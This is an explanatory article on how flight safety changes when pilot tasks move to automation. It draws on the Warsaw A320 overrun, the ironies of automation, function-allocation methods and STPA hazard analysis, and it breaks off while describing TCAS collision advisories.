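# How safety changes when a task moves from a human pilot to an automated agent

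## Why safety depends on the whole system and not on each part

An airliner's flight depends on pilots, air traffic controllers and automatic equipment working together. Over the past century, engineers have moved one task after another from the people in the cockpit to the equipment, including holding a heading, working out the aircraft's position, monitoring the engines and, at many airports, landing in fog. Before each transfer, someone has to judge whether the flight will remain as safe. How rarely the new equipment breaks down is usually the easier part to assess. Safety also depends on how well the equipment's work fits with that of the remaining people, whose work changes after the transfer.

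A modern airliner is flown by two pilots with different roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or by setting targets for the automation. The pilot monitoring (called "pilot not flying" in older documents) watches the flight path and instruments, talks to air traffic control and checks what the other pilot does. The captain commands the aircraft throughout, but the captain and first officer commonly take turns as pilot flying.

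The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold whatever the pilots have selected, such as an altitude, a heading or a rate of descent. Before departure, pilots also enter the route into the flight management computer as a series of named points. The computer calculates position, path and speeds along the route and sends steering commands to the autopilot, so a wrong entry at the gate can turn the aircraft the wrong way hours later.

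Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and clear each one by radio to climb, turn, descend or land. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) attribute the safety of this system to deliberate slack. Controllers work in separate sectors with carefully limited handovers between them, and they leave enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Engineers call such a system loosely coupled, as opposed to a tightly coupled system, in which a change in one part quickly affects many others.

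An automated agent is equipment or software that carries out a task a pilot used to do, whether it follows fixed rules or learned its behaviour from data. Examples include a 1930s autopilot and a neural network that recognises runways. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design guidance, similarly defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out.

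A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s could carry five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Clear long-range voice radio let pilots communicate without a Morse code specialist. Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which computes position from the aircraft's own accelerations, displaced the navigator during the 1960s and 1970s. The flight engineer, who managed fuel, electrics, hydraulics and engines, stayed longest. Automatic system controllers and central warning screens let the Boeing 767 and Airbus A310 enter service in the early 1980s with only two pilots. Pilots took over part of each job, and now tune the radios, type in the route and work through the fault checklists. Flying became far safer over the same decades, so smaller crews are compatible with greater safety. But jet engines, better simulators and new warning systems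 also arrived in those decades, so the trend doesn't show how much any one crew change helped or hurt. A proposal called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would go further and leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise.

### The Warsaw overrun

Component reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. An emergent safety property belongs to the whole system and comes from how its parts interact, so nobody can determine it by examining a single part. For example, a landing gear switch may be reliable, but whether the aircraft can stop on a wet runway depends on the combination of the switch, tyres, water, speed, crew and runway length.

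On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt approached Warsaw as a weather front crossed the airport. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the tower warned the crew of wind shear, an abrupt change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The pilot flying added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. The tower also reported a light wind from ahead and to the right. But the wind had shifted, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot had banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

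For those nine seconds the aircraft barely slowed. The A320 had three means of stopping. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to reduce its lift, would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both sides to be spinning at a set fraction of a reference speed. These conditions were meant to keep the spoilers and reversers from deploying in the air, which can bring an aircraft down. Two years earlier a reverser had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died.

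*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) explains why the conditions stayed unmet for so long. The aircraft weighed just under 59 tonnes. At 149 knots its wings still carried 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing one shock absorber took 6.3 tonnes, so compressing both took 12.6. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they couldn't meet the weight condition until enough weight was already there. Even after a perfectly level landing, they would have been delayed by about four seconds, until the speed had fallen to about 143 knots. The wheel-speed condition wasn't met either, because the light load, worn tyres and standing water made the wheels skim over the surface (aquaplane) instead of spinning up.

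When the left gear finally compressed, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Of the 70 people on board, the captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable, though it noted the worn tyres, and attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The pilots had not reacted to a tailwind visible on their displays, and they had continued a landing they could still have abandoned. The Commission added that design features had limited the use of the brakes, that the crew could not override the lock-out, and that the manual gave too little information on how extra speed lengthens a landing. The cockpit pairing was also unusual. One captain was testing another and had left him too much independence.

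Leyman, an engineer with earlier connections to Airbus, calculated how the stopping distance would have changed if one circumstance had been different. In his model, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop. If one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to trigger braking, as on the later A330, it would have stopped at 2,745 metres. (His text gives 2,510, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) That is less than 100 metres inside the runway, a thin margin for a model that includes estimated inputs. Keeping speed and tailwind within the airline's own limits would have reduced the distance further, to about 2,225 metres, partly because the slower aircraft would have compressed its shock absorbers at once. Without aquaplaning, it would have stopped at about 2,350 metres. Leyman concluded that picking out a single cause was not useful, and his figures support this.

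### What "emergent" claims

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) uses the term "component interaction accidents" for losses in which every part meets its requirements but the combination causes harm. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected such legs to do. The software's specification treated those signals as touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface.

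She argues that safety is emergent because it can't be judged from a part alone. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and estimate its reliability, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it will sit in. Similarly, pilots may carry out a landing procedure equally reliably in two aircraft, and the procedure may be safe in one and dangerous in the other. On her account, a system is kept safe by constraints on how its parts behave towards each other. In a chemical reactor she describes, the constraint concerns the position of the catalyst valve relative to that of the water valve. The hazard-search method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) builds on this idea.

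Leveson also explains that the older approach of studying parts one by one works if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and if there is no feedback between parts. These conditions hold for many structures and simple machines, but not for a cockpit, where pilots adjust their actions to what the automation does.

Safety is emergent in the modest sense that an analyst has to examine the relations between parts in the conditions in which they will work. This does not make the outcome mysterious or impossible to predict. Leyman explained the Warsaw landing with some aerodynamics and a table of distances. He succeeded because he put lift, weight, water and logic into one calculation, and further study of the switch alone would not have produced the same answer. Leveson calls emergent properties "irreducible" at their own level, yet grants that the shape of an apple is eventually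 explainable in terms of its cells. Her wording leaves room for a sceptic to object that "emergent" only means "not yet analysed", and the sceptic would be right that the word does not excuse leaving an interaction unexamined.

An airliner's safety depends partly on its reliability. A train can stop when its signals fail, but an aircraft at 11,000 metres has to keep flying, so enough of its parts must keep working. Leveson's statement that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" is therefore too strong for an airliner as a whole. It is correct for a single part, since a part that always fails into a harmless state can fail often without hurting anyone.

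Aviation's history shows that reliable parts improve safety only up to a point. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues recount how early engineers tried to make aircraft safe with durable components, then with duplicates, and then had to deal with causes that could disable all the duplicates at once. In one airliner, an overflowing galley sink flooded all four generator control units, which sat close together beneath it. As a hypothetical example, if each of two units fails independently on one flight in 10,000, both fail together on one flight in 100 million. If a leak also disables both on one flight in a million, double failures become about a hundred times as frequent. Making each unit more reliable would barely reduce that rate, because the leak causes nearly all the double failures.

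### Why a machine does not simply take a person's place

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, cite analyses in which breakdowns in human performance contribute to 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps. They criticize as superficial some people's conclusion that the cure is to remove the human. The figure covers only flights on which something went wrong, so it leaves out those on which a pilot caught a wrong clearance or a failing instrument. Removing the pilot removes these catches along with the errors. McCormick and colleagues therefore require that automation, once responsible for a critical decision, make every contribution to safety that a human pilot made in that role, including handling situations that nobody planned for.

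Automating a task also changes the work of the people who remain. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial process plants but drew examples from flight decks. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, yet they leave the operator every task they cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

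Monitoring an automated process is poor preparation for taking control of it. Manual skill decays without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when they take over. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

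Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Pilots have more to do than that, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly, but they still find monitoring difficult. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training people. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

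Bainbridge undermined the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. This belief was later called the substitution myth, a phrase that goes back to Sarter and colleagues (1997). *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) extended the argument to design methods that divide tasks using a list like the one psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published in 1951. That list sets out what humans do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding fast and repeating routine tasks. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argue that dividing tasks this way fails because automation transforms the practice it enters and people adapt their skills and routines to it. They want designers to ask how people and machines can get along together.

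De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that functions pass to machines where machines perform better. They add that many of the refined alternatives have been tried only in laboratories, and that the 1951 report already identified problems later known as the ironies of automation. But they defend the list as a theory that explains which tasks people have automated, and explicitly not as a guide to engineering decisions. Dekker and Woods's point therefore still applies to anyone who has to plan a transfer.

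Studies of working crews support the claim that safety depends on the whole system. Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator sessions, and found that new automation had benefited safety but also placed new demands on pilots' knowledge, as their role shifted towards managing the equipment and handling anomalies. Pilots describing incidents asked "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" Designers confronted with the same kind of breakdown replied that the system had "performed as designed". As at Warsaw, the pilots' confusion and the designers' reply could both be justified. Much remains unknown about newer divisions of work, and Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, still list their effect among the subjects that need research.

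One transfer can produce several kinds of effect, some good and some bad:

- New tasks: someone has to set up the automation, watch it and sometimes overrule it.
- Lost checks: a second person no longer hears, sees or questions a decision.
- Changed errors: slips at the controls give way to wrong entries and wrong expectations.
- New couplings: one bad input reaches several functions at once, as a faulty sensor did in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.
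- Faded skills: pilots lose practice in work they may suddenly have to resume.
- Errors prevented: the equipment rules out mistakes people used to make, as the A320's lock-out does for spoilers selected in flight.

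## Recording what the pilot does and deciding what to hand over

Before handing a task to an automated agent, a planner needs to record how pilots do it now. Many of the checks that keep a flight safe are habits of two people working side by side, and a planner who hasn't written them down won't notice when they disappear.

### Describing the task

Task analysis breaks a goal, such as descending to a runway, into smaller tasks until each one is simple enough to describe. For each task, the analyst writes down what prompts it, what information the pilot uses, what the pilot does, how much time there is and who would notice a mistake. It also helps to record whether the task is continuous, like following a glide path, or a single step, like lowering the landing gear, and whether the pilot has to look away from the flight instruments to do it. Two tasks that are easy separately may be impossible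 to do at the same time if the pilot has to look somewhere different for each.

The description should include the purpose of each action. In *A First Look at the Evolution of Flight Crew Requirements*, Feary (2018) proposed a model of the functions a flight needs from its crew, whether a human or a machine performs them. If the heading knob is removed, the pilot no longer has to turn it, but a human or a machine still has to make sure that the aircraft turns to the heading the controller intended.

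One action can also serve two purposes. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report on Georgia Tech work for NASA, describes how pilots dial every new altitude clearance into a panel during descent. The number sets the autopilot's target and stays in view to remind them how low the controller has allowed the aircraft to go. A task list with only "enter altitude" would leave out the reminder.

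Manuals are a good source for a first draft, but each describes the work as one airline prescribes it. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on interviews that FAA and industry specialists held with eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organization. Even airlines with similar equipment checked their entries in the flight management computer differently. At some, pilots read out the entry and then looked for it on the chart, while at others they started from the chart. Some airlines let pilots enter the expected departure route before the clearance arrived. This leaves more time for checking, but the crew may not notice if the actual clearance is different.

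Equipment can also depend on pilots' checks that look minor. The working group noted that some holding patterns (racetrack-shaped waiting paths) stored in navigation databases are wrong, and that the system relies on pilots to catch the errors. Regulators may also accept less capable equipment because a pilot will make up for it. For example, on an aircraft that doesn't automatically correct its computed position at the runway, a pilot can use a map to confirm that the position is within 1,000 feet at the start of the take-off roll. If a planner removed this check without knowing its purpose, the same navigation equipment would no longer be good enough for the operation.

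Observers on ordinary flights can record work that manuals leave out. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers watch a sample of an airline's normal flights and note the threats crews meet, the errors they make and how they handle both. The working group analysed over 2,200 observers' written accounts of flights where they had rated the crew's use of automation as outstanding, marginal or poor. Making the required callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the automation is in and so about what it will do next. Crews who avoided it had thought ahead about what each mode would do and had briefed each other in more detail than the procedures required, which a designer working only from the procedures would leave out.

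However, many crews didn't work this way. When a controller's instruction disturbed the planned descent, it seemed to be accepted practice to let the automation handle it. A task description should therefore cover the range of normal practice, because one based only on the best crews will credit pilots with catching problems that many of them would miss.

An observer can see that a pilot slowed down early, but not why. Interviews help, but Holbrook (2024) points out in *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* that pilots may forget details of routine successes or consider them too unimportant to mention. Holbrook's simulation study used a cued think-aloud method, in which pilots describe their thinking afterwards, with prompts to help them remember.

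Incident and accident reports can reveal decisions that procedures don't cover. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) traced pilots' actions and decisions through 20 incident reports and five accident investigations. In several cases the checklists worked, but pilots found it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning a diversion. That decision belongs in the task description even if no checklist contains it. The sample was small and FAA staff had picked the five accidents as relevant examples, so the study can't show how often pilots face this decision.

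### How often pilots step in

The LOSA Collaborative, which collects audit results, gave the working group combined data from 9,155 flights worldwide. Observers had recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights, or about 1,800 flights if that rate applies to the whole sample. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 per cent of normal flights.

Because the observers also watched uneventful flights, these figures are a better guide to normal flying than accident reports. But the malfunction figure doesn't show how serious the faults were, or how many would have caused harm if the crew had done nothing. It also comes from flights before 2013, at airlines that had taken part in an audit.

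The working group also reported that only one flight in ten follows the plan originally entered into the flight management computer. This figure is less reliable, because the group attributes it to LOSA data in one passage and to a single operator in another. That operator said that air traffic control changed something on the other nine flights. It is still reasonable to treat replanning as a normal part of the pilots' job, since both the observers and the operators described frequent changes.

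In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) looked for everyday behaviour that keeps flights safe, using recorded flight data and interviews with pilots and tower controllers. Researchers call such behaviour resilient, and commonly sort it into anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. For example, a pilot is anticipating when they slow down early because the controller will probably ask them to. If the controller does ask, the flight continues normally and nobody files a report. Interviews are well suited to finding behaviour like this, but they can't measure how many accidents it prevents.

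In the 2024 presentation, Holbrook gives a much higher figure, saying that pilots intervene to keep flights safe over 157,000 times for every accident that pilot error contributes to. If each flight with a malfunction counts as one intervention, and one flight in five has a malfunction (the LOSA rate), that works out to one such accident in about 785,000 flights. The ratio is large mainly because malfunctions are common and accidents are rare. Many of the malfunctions would probably have been harmless anyway, so the ratio does not mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they contribute to.

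### The incidents that pilots rescued

In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) use the working group's data to argue that automation must preserve people's ability to deal with surprises. They write that equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of the major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe, and that in over 45 per cent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction.

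These percentages come from only 20 incidents. The working group defined major incidents as events that an official board investigated but that did not qualify as accidents. It selected those that concerned flight path management, had occurred since a 1996 FAA report and had a final investigation report by July 2009. Members read each report and assigned it to categories on an online form. They relied on the investigators' findings and did not re-examine the evidence.

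On this count of 20 incidents, 55 per cent is 11. The 45 per cent figure for cases without a procedure is harder to interpret. The working group generally calculated its percentages over all the incidents in a set, so the figure probably means about nine of the 20. As Neogi and colleagues word it, it would be 45 per cent of the 11, or only about five.

Investigating boards also choose which incidents to examine. The working group thought that unexpected failures had prompted many of these investigations, which would push both percentages up. The figures therefore show that dangerous malfunctions without a procedure happen and that crews have survived them, but not what share of all dangerous malfunctions they make up. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 went out of control for a time north-west of Perth, after a software fault had let its computers use data from an accelerometer already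 known to be faulty. The aircraft's documents gave the pilots no specific instructions for this, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and experience.

The working group also reviewed 26 accidents, in which pilots performed worse than in the incidents. Malfunctions were a factor in 15 per cent of the accidents, or about four. Manual handling errors and coordination problems between the pilots each appeared in over 60 per cent. Comparing the accidents with the incidents can't give the pilots' success rate, because the group sorted events partly by how they ended. But a planner who read only the incidents would overlook errors that automation might prevent.

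### A heading instruction, check by check

Suppose an airliner is descending on autopilot and a controller radios the crew to turn left to heading 210. Typically, the pilot monitoring repeats the instruction over the radio (the read-back) while the pilot flying turns a knob until the panel shows 210. This takes a few seconds and involves many checks.

The table shows how two possible changes would affect them. With an automatic read-back, software recognises the controller's speech and answers, but the pilot flying still sets the heading. With automatic setting, the controller sends the heading as a digital message, and the equipment turns the aircraft without waiting for a pilot.

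| Check today | With an automatic read-back | With automatic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots hear the call sign and the heading | Remains, if both keep listening | Disappears |
| The controller compares the read-back with the intended heading | Tests what the software understood, not what a pilot understood | Disappears, unless the equipment returns the message for checking |
| The pilot flying compares the read-back with what they heard | Remains, but the second version comes from software | Disappears |
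| The pilot monitoring compares the selected heading with what they heard | Remains, but this pilot no longer has to say the number | Disappears as an independent check |
| Either pilot questions a heading that leads towards a storm or high ground | Remains | Remains only if a pilot looks in time |
| Both pilots check that the autopilot is in heading mode | Remains | Remains if the pilots notice the change |
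| Both pilots watch the aircraft turn and level its wings on the new heading | Remains | Remains if the pilots know the intended heading |
| Other crews on the frequency notice that the wrong aircraft has answered | Remains | Disappears |
| The controller watches the turn on radar | Remains | Remains |

An automatic read-back can remove a check even when it is accurate. When a pilot reads back a heading of 210, the controller learns what someone in the cockpit understood. If software reads it back, the pilot flying may have heard 310, and the controller won't know until the aircraft turns the wrong way. The pilot monitoring might still catch the error, but only by listening to an exchange they no longer have to take part in.

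If the selected heading were set automatically, it would come from the same data as the heading in the message on the pilots' other screen. Pilots who compared the two would find that they agree even if the controller had sent the message to the wrong aircraft.

Automatic setting also has benefits, because nobody can mishear the number or turn the knob too far. An invented example shows how the benefits and drawbacks might balance. Suppose that in 100,000 instructions, pilots set the wrong heading 100 times and the other pilot catches 90 of these errors. Controllers also issue 20 mistaken headings, and the crew questions 15 of them. That leaves 15 uncorrected errors, ten from pilots and five from controllers. Now suppose that the equipment sets the wrong heading only once, but the crew, no longer involved in every turn, questions only five of the 20 mistaken instructions. There are now 16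 uncorrected errors, even though the equipment sets the wrong heading one hundredth as often as the pilots did.

If the equipment instead displayed the heading and waited for a pilot to accept it, the crew might again question 15 of the mistaken instructions, leaving only six errors. This assumes that pilots think before they accept, and the working group's evidence suggests that they may not always do so. Observers found that crews often skipped or shortened cross-checks of computer entries, which rarely affected the flight path because the data were nearly always right. One operator called the problem a "lack of suspicion". Other operators feared that pilots would lose their feel for the right numbers once a ground office calculated them and sent them directly to the aircraft. The working group therefore doubted that requiring more checks would solve the problem.

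### Lists, levels and measures

Function allocation means deciding which agent performs which task. Under the Fitts list of 1951, a machine would set the heading and a human would judge whether the heading makes sense. But the pilot thinks about the number because they hear it and set it, and the list doesn't account for such connections between tasks. Johnson similarly criticizes the list for comparing the abilities of humans and machines without examining whether an agent's tasks fit together, who is responsible for the outcome or how the agents will interact.

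Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 report called humans poor *passive* monitors, although some people also read the list as proof that humans are bad at monitoring in general. A pilot may monitor poorly because the design leaves nothing to do but watch, in which case a better design can help.

Another approach is to choose how much of a task to automate. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest, the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides and acts while ignoring the human. Given the heading instruction, a computer at level five proposes the turn and carries it out if the pilot approves. At level six it gives the pilot a limited time to veto the turn, and at level seven it turns and then informs the pilot. A pilot who is busy for ten seconds would delay the turn at level five, but might miss the chance to stop it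 at level six.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this scheme in 2000. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A cockpit system could automatically receive the heading and compare it with a terrain map, but leave the decision to a pilot. Rating each stage separately is more useful to a planner than giving the whole task a single number, because it shows where a person still makes a judgement.

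Levels of automation still leave much of the design open. *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* is a list of questions by Wang, an executive at a company that develops autonomous aircraft. He asks whether the automation should explain the reason for a change as well as announce it, and whether it is safer for the pilot to overpower the automation while it is engaged or to disconnect it first. Two systems at the same level could differ on both points.

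Dividing a job between agents also creates coordination tasks that are in neither agent's original job description. Suppose a pilot controls the angle of the nose by hand while an autothrottle controls the speed. When the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows, the autothrottle adds power and the climb changes again. A pilot with both controls would coordinate them out of habit, but this pilot has to set a target speed, watch what the autothrottle does and allow for it.

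Johnson's report identifies eight issues that an allocation can raise and proposes a type of measure for each. The project applied these measures to four ways of dividing the work of an arrival and approach, from mostly manual to highly automated.

| Issue | What the measure covers |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many actions the pilot has to perform, and for how long |
| Incoherent allocation | Whether closely related functions go to different agents |
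| Mismatched authority and responsibility | How much monitoring the division forces on the pilot |
| Interruptions | How often the automation interrupts the pilot |
| Limits of the automation | How long the flight stays in conditions the automation handles badly, such as a descent that has to be steeper than programmed |
| Room to adapt | Whether pilots can change how they work as the situation changes |
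| Unstable work | How unpredictable the pilot's work becomes |
| Performance | Results such as thrust used, time to landing and broken altitude or speed restrictions |

Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh, who contributed to the project, developed these ideas further in a set of papers in 2014. They require, among other things, that each agent be able to perform each function it receives, perform all of them together, and manage the teamwork that the division creates. A Fitts list addresses only the first requirement. A pilot may be able to monitor the descent, answer the radio and deal with a fault, but not do all three in the same minute.

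The measures can conflict, and the list doesn't specify how much extra monitoring is acceptable in return for a smoother descent. The measures are useful mainly because they prompt a planner to look for drawbacks that a comparison of abilities would leave out. Planners can then use computer simulations of an allocation to estimate some of these drawbacks before anyone builds the equipment.

### Performing a task and answering for it

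An authority–responsibility mismatch occurs when one agent performs a task and another is responsible for its outcome. If equipment turns the aircraft to the wrong heading, the captain is still responsible for the flight, so the captain has to monitor the equipment or have the other pilot do it. Neogi and colleagues treat this monitoring as an extra task that the mismatch creates for the responsible agent. It takes time and information, so the planner should include it in the task description.

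Johnson's highly automated arrangement shows how easily a planner can overlook the pilot's work of checking the computer. Controllers' instructions go straight into the flight management computer, which plans the path and steers the aircraft. The allocation assigns the pilot to manage items such as flaps and landing gear and to work through the procedures. The pilot must also verify that the computer is using the right data and can meet the controller's restrictions, but the allocation does not explicitly assign this work to anyone.

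Neogi and colleagues give another example from electric aircraft that take off vertically. Earlier studies had found such aircraft hard to control as they slowed and their weight shifted from the wings to the rotors, so designers proposed an automatic hover mode. Depending on the version, it could engage by itself below a certain speed, slow the aircraft at a set rate or bring it to a stop at a chosen point. Each version would relieve the pilot of difficult handling, but some could make it harder to follow what the aircraft is doing and require frequent checks of the displays.

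Mismatches of this kind are neither new nor always harmful. A captain is already responsible for what the first officer does, but the first officer can explain what they intend, and the captain knows the job from experience. A pilot responsible for an automated agent needs similar advantages, which Neogi and colleagues list as awareness of the situation, time to respond and the skill to intervene. If the equipment can put the aircraft in danger within two seconds and the pilot needs five to understand what is happening, making the pilot responsible adds no protection. The designer then has to slow the equipment down, restrict what it can do or provide another safeguard.

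### Choosing by ability or by the need for rescue

There is a good case for giving each task to whichever agent does it better. Many flying tasks, such as holding an altitude, have clear standards, and equipment meets them more consistently than a tired person. The working group credited automated systems with reducing workload and improving safety and precision. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the aircraft's automatic protection against a stall (a sudden loss of lift) helped the crew. If a task is kept manual so that pilots stay in practice, their ordinary errors can occur on every flight, while the benefit comes only in a rare emergency.

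The alternative is to start with the reason for having a human on board. If the pilot is there to handle unforeseen situations, the planner can ask what the pilot would need to know, practise and control to handle them. The planner initially leaves the pilot the routine tasks that provide this knowledge, practice and control, then uses automation to help where a person is likely to fail, for example through fatigue or forgetfulness. On a long flight, the pilot might make the major changes of heading and altitude, while the automation holds the aircraft steady in between and reminds the pilot when the next change is due.

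Neogi and colleagues argue that an allocation of tasks should strengthen, or at least preserve, people's ability to recover from surprises. They think designers of the new electric aircraft will have to rely on humans for such recoveries for the foreseeable future. Like Bainbridge, they worry about people having to step in without the awareness they need.

This approach could reverse the roles of pilot and machine for the heading instruction. The pilots would hear, read back and set the heading as they do today, while the equipment would receive the same instruction digitally and warn them if the selected heading differed. In the invented example, the pilot monitoring misses ten wrong settings in 100,000 instructions. If the equipment caught nine of these, one would remain, along with the five mistaken instructions that the crew had failed to question. The total of six errors is the same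 as when the equipment proposes the turn and a pilot accepts it. But the result would depend less on how carefully pilots checked each turn before accepting it, because they would still take part in every turn. The drawbacks are a slower response, more work for the crew and possible false alarms.

The evidence for this second approach is incomplete. The working group's incidents show that pilots sometimes rescue flights without a procedure, but not which routine tasks prepared them to do so. Neogi and colleagues list the effect of task allocation on human resilience as a gap in current knowledge. Experiments on monitoring can test parts of the argument, such as whether pilots who carry out a task notice faults sooner than pilots who only watch it.

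The case for keeping a task manual therefore depends largely on what pilots learn by doing it. Setting headings and altitudes helps them keep track of where the aircraft is going, which they would need to know in almost any emergency. They learn very little from adjusting the cabin temperature, so there is much less reason to keep that task manual if a machine does it better.

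## Finding hazards that arise when nothing has failed

After describing a task and deciding who should do it, a planner needs to work out how the new arrangement could hurt someone. Aircraft engineers have long used two methods based on failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each part could fail and trace the consequences. In a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event, such as an aircraft that can't brake, and work back to the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination.

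Both methods are good at finding the effects of a broken pump or a severed wire. They help less with an accident like the one at Warsaw, where the logic kept the spoilers retracted, as its designers had specified. A fault tree can include events that aren't breakages, such as "the logic locks out the spoilers on a wet runway", but an engineer has to think of them first, and asking what can fail does little to prompt that. Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to help analysts find such hazards by asking which commands could be dangerous, and in what circumstances.

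### The four steps of STPA

Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, describe the standard method in four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses nobody involved will accept, such as deaths or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft on paths that will bring them too close together. The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts the designers can change.

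In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each agent sends commands to the things it controls and receives feedback from them. Each agent also has a process model, its representation of the current situation. A pilot's process model is what the pilot believes about the aircraft, while an autopilot's consists of stored values, such as the selected altitude.

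Next, the analyst goes through the commands and looks for unsafe control actions. A command to extend the spoilers is safe on the runway and dangerous in the air, so each entry has to include the context. There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and landing an airliner provides examples of all of them:

- Nobody gives it when the situation requires it: the spoilers stay in after touchdown.
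- Someone gives it when it is dangerous: a thrust reverser deploys in flight.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: the spoilers extend nine seconds after the first wheels touch.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon: the pilot releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast.

Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. An agent may give a bad command because its feedback is missing or its process model is wrong. Or it may give the right command, but the equipment doesn't carry it out. STPA therefore includes component failures as one kind of cause among several. The analyst uses the scenarios to write safety constraints, such as "the reversers must not deploy in flight", and requirements that enforce them.

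The hazards an analyst finds depend heavily on the diagram. An analyst who leaves out the air traffic controller will never ask what happens when the controller contradicts the equipment. Elizebeth and colleagues contributed expertise in STPA and had regulators, manufacturers, helicopter pilots and others review their findings in workshops. This makes the result less dependent on one person's knowledge, but a different team could still draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

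### How a resolution advisory works

Responding to a collision warning is a good worked example because airlines already fly some aircraft where the pilot does it and others where the autopilot can.

Most airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system, usually TCAS II. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. The article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains that the system works independently of air traffic control and takes no account of the aircraft's clearance or the pilot's intentions. This lets it catch a controller's mistake, but it also leads to commands that seem pointless to the crew. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards an assigned level just below another aircraft, the system assumes the climb will continue and may command the crew to level off, which they were about to do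 anyway. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, "level off" commands made up 65 per cent of the advisories in a European radar study.

The first alert is usually a traffic advisory, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. The FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) puts it at 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. If the danger persists, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to manoeuvre vertically or to avoid certain vertical speeds. If both aircraft have the system, their units exchange messages so that they don't send both aircraft the same way.

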